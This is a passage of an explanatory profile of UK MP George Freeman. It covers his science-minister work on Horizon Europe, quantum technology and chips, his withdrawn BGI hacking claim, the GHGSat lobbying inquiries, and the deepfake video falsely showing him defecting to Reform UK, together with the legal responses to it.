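Freeman was out of government during Liz Truss's short premiership. In the leadership contest that followed, he first supported Penny Mordaunt and then urged her to back Rishi Sunak. Sunak won and reappointed him on 26 October 2022, this time as a Minister of State at BEIS. On 7 February 2023 Sunak created a separate Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and Freeman moved there at the same rank.

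Science now had a Secretary of State in the Cabinet, as Rabin and others had wanted. Michelle Donelan held the post, so she made many of the announcements that Freeman might once have made.

On 6 April 2023 the department published Plan B, its alternative to Horizon, under the name Pioneer. According to Times Higher Education's *Pioneer* (2023), it would run until 2028 and use £14.6 billion set aside for Horizon. The money would go to individual researchers, innovation, international projects and infrastructure. Donelan explained the plan in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, while Freeman answered MPs' written questions. According to Parallel Parliament's *Science and Technology* (2023), one MP asked which fields Pioneer's promised "moon shots" would cover. Freeman replied that Horizon was still the preferred outcome and that the department would seek more views.

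Science|Business' *Plan P* (2023) reported that leading British scientists were ambivalent about Pioneer and still firmly favoured Horizon. Their preference was understandable, because Britain could replace the money but could not on its own replace a system that brings together research teams from dozens of countries. Freeman more or less admitted that Pioneer was partly a bargaining tool when he told Church that having other ways to spend the money was "helpful for negotiations".

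By then Britain and the EU had removed the main obstacle to Britain joining Horizon Europe by agreeing new trade rules for Northern Ireland, the Windsor Framework. Only the price was still in dispute. Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, settled it in a call on 6 September 2023. The UK government's *UK joins Horizon Europe under a new bespoke deal*, published the next day, sets out the terms.

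Britain joined Horizon Europe until the programme ends in 2027. It paid nothing for the years its researchers had missed, and its contributions began in January 2024. If British scientists win significantly less than Britain pays in, it will receive compensation automatically, which the original terms did not provide. Britain also joined Copernicus, but it stayed out of Euratom and set aside up to £650 million for its own fusion programme until 2027.

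Freeman says he "oversaw" the renegotiation, and he later named it among his proudest achievements. Horizon was in his official brief, and Vivienne Stern of Universities UK called it an "awesome legacy". But Sunak made the decisions that unblocked it. Freeman said that the Prime Minister had "instructed the team to negotiate". The government's announcement quoted Sunak, Donelan and more than a dozen people in science and industry, but not Freeman. He deserves credit for continuing to argue for Horizon under two Prime Ministers and for working on a fallback, but it would be too generous to say that he secured the agreement.

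### Quantum technology and chips

Freeman's brief at DSIT also included quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of very small particles to build new kinds of computers and sensors. The government's strategy of March 2023 promised £2.5 billion over ten years. That timescale is a weakness, because governments fix departmental budgets only a few years ahead, so most of the money depended on future ministers.

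The semiconductor strategy followed in May, with £1 billion for the companies and laboratories that design and make computer chips. Labour said it lacked ambition, and one British start-up pointed out that £1 billion was less than the cost of a single basic chip factory. The United States had pledged $52 billion and the EU €11 billion. Paul Scully, the technology minister, was responsible for the strategy, but Freeman defended it in his interview with Church. He said Britain should spend its money where it was already strong, and pointed to South Wales, where companies work on materials that may replace silicon in some chips.

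That is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but he then oversold it by naming South Wales alongside China, Holland and the United States as one of the world's leading chip centres. He left out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

### The BGI claim

On 8 March 2023 Freeman answered for the government in a debate on genomics and national security. The government had awarded BGI, a Chinese genetics company, an £11 million Covid testing contract in 2021, and some MPs worried about the company's access to British data. *Chinese firm awarded contract after attempting to hack NHS data, minister claims* (Lynch, 2023) reported that Freeman called BGI a "danger point". He said that as life sciences minister in 2014, he had been about to pay tribute to BGI's work when officials told him that Genomics England was suffering "several hack attacks from BGI each week".

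Government sources said within hours that there was no evidence for this. BGI said it was "incredulous" and had never been involved in hacking anyone. Freeman then wrote to correct the official record of the debate, and Hansard's *Genomics and National Security* (2023) now reads, "There is no evidence of attempted hacking of Genomics England in 2014 from BGI." At the same time, he corrected a statement that partly credited the discovery of DNA's structure to "the great Mary Black", when he meant Rosalind Franklin.

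In a later written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government repeated that there was no recorded evidence against BGI. It added that Genomics England, like most organisations, regularly faced attempts to get into its systems, and that none had succeeded. KL1 Radio's *Minister withdraws claim Chinese company attempted to hack NHS database in 2014* reports that critics called the correction "alarming".

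Freeman's correction did not explain what his officials had told him in 2014. He may have remembered a general warning about cyber attacks and blamed the wrong culprit. Either way, he had made a serious accusation in Parliament against a named company, with nothing on record to support it.

### What he said about AI

Freeman was partly responsible for AI only in his first term, when BEIS shared the Office for AI with the culture and digital department. After he returned, Scully was responsible for the office. At DSIT, Viscount Camrose became Minister for AI and Intellectual Property on 7 March 2023. Scully handled AI in the Commons, and Donelan was senior to both. The official list of Freeman's duties at DSIT includes the "regulation of innovation" but does not mention AI.

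Freeman told Church that the EU had decided to "regulate for one thing called AI". He said Britain saw AI as a set of technologies with very different uses, and wanted to "regulate the application". For example, a medical regulator would deal with software that reads scans, and a transport regulator with self-driving cars. TIGRR had proposed something similar in 2021, when it recommended treating AI in healthcare as a medical device.

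He exaggerated the difference between the British and EU approaches. The EU's draft law also put most of its duties on particular uses, such as hiring and policing, and made them stricter as the risk rose. Under the British approach, no single regulator is responsible for a fault in a general-purpose system, which can be used in hundreds of applications. Article 22, which Freeman had wanted to remove, is itself a rule about one use of computers, making serious decisions about people.

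The government had set out its approach in March 2023 in a white paper, a formal statement of policy. Giulia Gentile, who studies AI regulation at the London School of Economics, said the paper gave the impression that ministers were "allowing innovation to triumph as a value in itself" without considering the wider disruption to society.

Church also asked Freeman about a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could replace the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. Freeman was not worried. He said new technologies had always created at least as many jobs as they replaced, and people in repetitive and stressful work could move to something better if the government helped them learn new skills. His claim about the past is well supported, but his argument depends on there still being plenty of work that people do better than machines, which AI puts in doubt. New jobs also often go to different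 people from those who lost the old ones.

### The second resignation

Freeman told Church that much of his interest in science was personal. His father, the jockey Arthur Freeman, had head injuries and very poor mental health, and died shortly after the two were reunited when Freeman was 18. This had made him curious about neuroscience and about what his father's medical records might have shown.

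He resigned on 13 November 2023, during a reshuffle, though he said he had told the chief whip in September that he wanted to leave. In his letter to Sunak, he said he wanted to focus on his health, his family and "life beyond the front bench", according to Times Higher Education's *Science minister George Freeman quits in UK Cabinet reshuffle* (2023). He listed Horizon and the creation of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky research, among his proudest achievements.

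In January 2024 he gave another reason, writing in a blog post that his mortgage was rising that month from £800 to £2,000, which he "simply couldn't afford to pay on a ministerial salary" (ITV News, *Former Tory minister George Freeman quit £118,000 job*, 2024). He also wrote that he had been "so exhausted, bust and depressed" that he was starting to lose his optimism (Times Higher Education, *Ex-science minister says he quit over mortgage bill increase*, 2024). So the two accounts are compatible, although he had left the money out of his letter.

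Some of his constituents criticised him, unsurprisingly given his salary of about £118,000. Resigning cut his pay by around £32,000, to an MP's £86,584, while his mortgage payments were due to rise by £14,400 a year. Resigning made financial sense only if he could earn more outside Parliament, which he was allowed to do as a backbencher but not as a minister.

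## What has he done since leaving government?

Freeman held Mid Norfolk at the July 2024 general election, but his majority fell from 22,594 to 3,054. Labour won nationally, which put him in opposition for the first time since he entered Parliament.

In October 2024 Freeman joined the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which examined his old department, DSIT. On his website he calls himself the committee's deputy chair, but its 2026 transcripts list him as an ordinary member, so the deputy post may be informal.

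On 28 January 2025, Keir Starmer's government also named him trade envoy to Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Brunei (Hansard, 2025). Trade envoys are unpaid volunteers from any party who promote British exports and investment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Prime Minister's Trade Envoy Programme* (2022). The Philippine Embassy in London says David Cameron made Freeman Britain's first envoy to the Philippines in 2014. In his new term, he discussed science, defence, infrastructure and digital banking with the ambassador.

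He also chairs the all-party group on the polar regions, having been the minister responsible for the British Antarctic Survey. His website still listed all three posts in late November 2026.

### Questions to ministers

On 17 March 2026 Freeman questioned Patrick Vallance, the science minister, about science and foreign policy. The two had worked together in the last government, when Vallance was chief scientific adviser and set out a framework called "own-collaborate-access". Under it, Britain would decide for each important technology whether to build its own capability, develop the technology with allies, or rely on access to what others made.

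Freeman said witnesses understood the framework but wanted to know what it meant for them. He asked Vallance which technologies had changed category as the world became less stable. It was a good question, because the framework is not much use to a company until ministers say where its technology belongs. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Vallance replied that Britain wanted to "own" quantum technology and fusion but could not completely own AI. Freeman also saw "a huge opportunity" to lure back British scientists from NASA, which the Trump administration was cutting.

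Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State at DSIT, gave evidence next, on 8 July. The transcript, also titled the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), shows Freeman supporting much of what the government was doing. His main worry was universities. He had heard that 42 per cent were running deficits and 80 per cent were on course to, and he thought many had come to depend on money from overseas, especially China. He also complained that DSIT had become "very AI-focused" and felt very London-focused, so that some regional clusters felt left behind. Kendall rejected this and mentioned her recent visit to a materials chemistry centre in Liverpool.

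DSIT funded university research, but the Department for Education was responsible for universities. Freeman therefore asked who the universities minister was and when Kendall and her top civil servant, Emran Mian, had last met that minister. Mian said Vallance met the minister, Jacqui Smith, "very regularly", but didn't know when they had last met. In his first ministerial job, Freeman had worked across two departments to deal with this kind of gap.

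He then turned to the arts and humanities, which he said he had come to see as vital despite being a "card-carrying science advocate". Universities had told the committee that more research money was going to commercial work in the creative industries and less to the core research behind it. Kendall said she was not promoting any shift of money from the arts and humanities to science.

The new government disbanded Kendall's department, DSIT, before the end of the month. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported on 22 July that peers had asked the government about this decision and what would happen to funding and strategy for AI and science. Anything Kendall had promised Freeman as head of DSIT now depended on other departments.

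Before questioning Kendall, Freeman declared that he advised a charity called the Quantum Biology Foundation and a quantum investment fund called Firgun Ventures, and that he advised the Pioneer Group on raising money for UK research clusters. MPs may have outside jobs if they declare them. But his committee examines government spending on quantum technology and regional clusters, so some of this work is very close to what he asks ministers about, and he had already got into trouble over a similar overlap.

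### Aerosol Shield

Ministers must ask for advice before taking an outside job within two years of leaving office. Until 2025 they asked the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which considered whether the job might be a reward for something the minister had done in office, and whether the employer would gain unfairly from inside information or contacts. ACOBA could attach conditions to a job, and the ministerial code required former ministers to follow them, but ACOBA could not punish anyone who didn't.

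Freeman broke these rules after leaving the transport department in 2020. He earned £5,000 as a consultant to Aerosol Shield, a company that made protective equipment, without asking ACOBA first. While ACOBA was looking into this, he told it about other roles, including one with Ryse Hydrogen. The Dereham Times reported that he had taken up four roles without first seeking advice.

He apologised in 2021 and said he had "acted in good faith". The Cabinet Office found that he had broken the rules but had not intended to conceal anything from the public. That seems plausible, since he volunteered the other roles himself, though four is a lot to overlook. Boris Johnson still made him science minister that September.

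### GHGSat

After resigning in November 2023, Freeman asked the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) for advice before taking on new roles. ACOBA's *Freeman, George* lists its letters to him, including one about advising the trustees of a charity, the Guy Foundation Family Trust. The letter that later mattered was about GHGSat, a company that uses satellites and aircraft to measure greenhouse gas emissions from industrial sites and sells the results to businesses, governments and investors. Freeman wanted to advise it part-time on business development and on the UK market for tracking emissions.

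In its *Advice letter*, ACOBA judged there was a low risk that the job was a reward. Freeman had not met GHGSat as a minister or made any decision specifically about it. He had decided to rejoin the Copernicus programme, but that probably pleased the whole satellite industry. ACOBA worried more about his contacts, because GHGSat had an interest in government policy on space and emissions.

It told him never to use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after he left office, until November 2025, he also could not:

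- lobby the UK government for GHGSat, or use his government contacts to influence policy or win it business or funding
- advise GHGSat on a bid or contract relating directly to the UK government's work
- lobby people he had met as a minister in other governments and organisations to win it business

Freeman assured ACOBA that he had already told the company he would not lobby for it. He started in April 2024 on £5,000 for eight hours' work a month, or £625 an hour. That is £60,000 a year, nearly twice the £32,000 ministerial salary he gave up by resigning. He left the job in March 2025.

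Three months later, the Sunday Times published extracts from his emails. According to the BBC's *MP refers himself to commissioner over 'cash for questions' claims*, he had asked a GHGSat director "what to ask about" while preparing written questions to ministers on space data and emissions tracking. In another email, he allegedly asked for help to "get the wording right" so he could "convert into parliamentary language".

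Freeman said he regularly asked experts to clarify "technical points and terminology", and that he did not believe he had done anything wrong. He referred himself to the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards, who investigates breaches of the MPs' code of conduct. He also complained to the police that someone had got into his emails without permission.

His defence is more convincing for the second email than for the first. An MP who asks about methane data needs the right terms, and a specialist company is an obvious place to check them. Asking a company "what to ask about" goes further, because it lets the company help choose the subject.

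Labour and the Liberal Democrats wanted the Conservatives to suspend Freeman. Downing Street said on 30 June that it had asked him to "step back" as trade envoy and that the role was suspended (Doherty, 2025, *Mid-Norfolk Tory MP suspended from trade role after referral to parliamentary watchdog*).

### The two rulings

The Standards Commissioner decided in August 2025 that the allegations did "not provide sufficient grounds" for a formal investigation. Freeman told the local paper that he was "delighted" and called the claims "unfounded" (Eastern Daily Press' *Norfolk MP in 'cash for questions' scandal cleared of conduct breach* (2025)). The Spectator's *'Cash for questions' Tory MP cleared* (2025) noted that he could stay on the science committee. "Cleared" is fair shorthand, but the commissioner declined to open a full investigation and so made no finding that he was innocent.

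The Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' inquiry took longer. Under a 2014 Act, people who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients may have to join a public register. The Registrar wrote to Freeman on 4 July, and he replied that his work did not need registering. In August the Registrar asked him to explain why his questions to ministers did not count as communications for a paying client. By 11 September he had not given a full answer, and the Registrar issued a formal notice requiring one.

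The next day the House of Commons authorities wrote on his behalf, advising that Article IX of the Bill of Rights of 1689 protects anything that forms part of proceedings in the House. The Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists closed the investigation on 6 October. The Registrar's *Summary of investigation* concludes that Freeman had "not conducted unregistered consultant lobbying" in this matter, partly because the Act does not cover questions an MP tables in the ordinary course of parliamentary business.

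Neither official ruled on whether he had kept to ACOBA's conditions. ACOBA's letter defined lobbying as communicating with the government "with a view to influencing" a decision, policy or contract in an employer's interests. A written question is a communication with the government, but the quoted emails don't settle whether Freeman meant his questions to help GHGSat or simply wanted the answers. He could have avoided the problem by asking an expert who wasn't paying him.

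It is unclear when he got the trade envoy post back. He was still suspended, or had been until very recently, when the commissioner's decision came out in late August 2025. The suspension had presumably ended by 17 March 2026, when he told the science committee about tensions in the South China Sea, "where I am a trade envoy".

### The fake defection

In October 2025, less than two weeks after the Registrar closed the GHGSat inquiry, a video of Freeman spread on social media. It appeared to show him in Westminster, announcing that he was leaving the Conservatives for Nigel Farage's party, Reform UK, because "the Conservative party has lost its way". The video was easy to believe because another Conservative MP, Danny Kruger, had defected to Reform in September.

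Freeman had not announced a defection to Reform UK. The fact-checking charity Full Fact found that his clothes and the background matched a video about Covid that he had posted on YouTube in April 2020, before Reform UK had its present name. Somebody had altered his mouth movements to fit a new soundtrack, creating a lip-sync deepfake. According to Full Fact's *Video of George Freeman MP announcing defection to Reform UK is fake*, the voice was stiff and unusually even, which suggested AI, though it could have been an impersonator. Full Fact also found a second suspected fake, in which he talked about seizing Norfolk farmland for development.

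He denied the defection on Facebook and reported the video to the authorities. In a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database, he said the video's makers had used his image and voice without permission and that this "should be an offence", whether or not the victim was an MP.

Meta, which owns Facebook, did not consider the video a breach of its rules. Freeman told PoliticsHome he was "pretty shocked". White (2025) reported on 4 November, in *Norfolk Tory MP told fake video is not a crime*, that Norfolk Police first recorded a possible "false communications" offence under the Online Safety Act 2023, then told Freeman the video was not a crime.

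The wording of the offence probably explains the change. To commit it, the sender must know that the message is false and intend it to cause real psychological or physical harm to people likely to see it. A video that fools voters about their MP's party could easily fail to meet that test.

Other laws would not have helped him much:

- It is an offence to make false statements about a candidate's character or conduct in order to affect an election. No general election was under way, so Freeman was not a candidate. It is also unclear whether the offence covers deepfakes, according to Full Fact's *Second reading briefing*.
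- Sharing sexual deepfakes without consent is a crime, but this video was not sexual.
- He could have sued for defamation, at his own expense, if he could find out who had made the video.

The government told Parliament in December 2025 that the Online Safety Act covers deepfakes when they are illegal or harmful to children (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This did not address Freeman's complaint that a deepfake like the one of him was legal.

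### A right to your own identity

Freeman has since called for "a fundamental right to identity protection in the digital age". He set out the idea in PoliticsHome's *As the first MP to be deepfaked*, citing Denmark's proposal to give people more control over their likeness through copyright law and proposals in some US states to limit unauthorised digital replicas.

Some of his claims about himself in the article are doubtful. He says he was the first MP to suffer this, but Full Fact had already seen suspected fake audio of Starmer and Wes Streeting. He also says he founded "one of the UK's earliest AI drug discovery companies in 2001". This must be Amedis, which he ran from that year but probably did not found.

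Arguing for a new law in another article for PoliticsHome, he compared political deepfakes to impersonating a police officer, which is a serious offence because the public must be able to trust a uniform. He said the police had told him that they and the Crown Prosecution Service would like to prosecute identity theft but there was "a gap in the law".

On 2 March 2026 he spoke in the first main Commons debate on the Representation of the People Bill, which would change election law. He called it "an important Bill" and supported some of its aims (Parallel Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026)). He was blunter at the July committee hearing, where he asked Kendall for a law that would make stealing someone's identity a crime, hold tech platforms responsible, and send directors who broke it to prison.

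His proposals would protect everyone's face and voice, not just those of politicians. It would be an offence to use them without consent to seriously misrepresent somebody. He would rely on general principles for the details, because he thinks ministers who write a new rule for each new technology are playing "whack-a-mole". This fits his work on the 2021 taskforce and his 2023 view that Britain should regulate what people do with AI. As with the taskforce's approach, loose rules would leave people guessing what they mean, which matters more when a wrong guess could send somebody to prison.

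Others have suggested narrower changes. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding an offence of digital identity theft to the Crime and Policing Bill, with Conservative support. The minister had earlier hesitated, fearing it would duplicate existing law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Full Fact wanted the government to make clear that election offences cover deepfakes. It also wanted campaigners to label any material that alters a politician's voice or image, naming the promoter and the party behind it. Labels would help with official campaign material, but whoever made the Freeman video was unlikely to add one.

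Any such law could also catch satirists, who have always put words into politicians' mouths without permission. Full Fact said that a new offence would need careful drafting to protect satire and parody, and Freeman distinguishes parody from what happened to him. One test would be whether a reasonable viewer would think the video was real, but this gets difficult to apply when somebody reposts an obvious joke from a comedy account without the context.

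Kendall told the committee in July that the government was "absolutely going to deal with" deepfakes of politicians. She promised a consultation on digital replicas and said she would look at labels for AI content over the summer and autumn. The Electoral Commission, which regulates elections, is developing an AI system to warn candidates about significant deepfakes within three hours of their appearing. Its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, pointed to a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election in which Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw from the race. Connolly won, but Rangarajan thought a similar fake in Britain would move "a significant amount of votes" (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*).

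The Representation of the People Bill had reached the Lords by the end of November, and several peers called for a ban on deepfakes of politicians and candidates. Baroness Hazarika, a Labour peer, used the Freeman and Connolly videos as examples. On 1 December, Mortimer (2026) reported in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that the government had refused, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell what is real online.

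That is a weak objection to a criminal offence, because courts decide whether documents are forged without a machine that can spot every forgery, and in Freeman's case Full Fact had found the original video. It is a reasonable objection to making platforms find and remove every deepfake automatically, because they would miss some and delete genuine videos.
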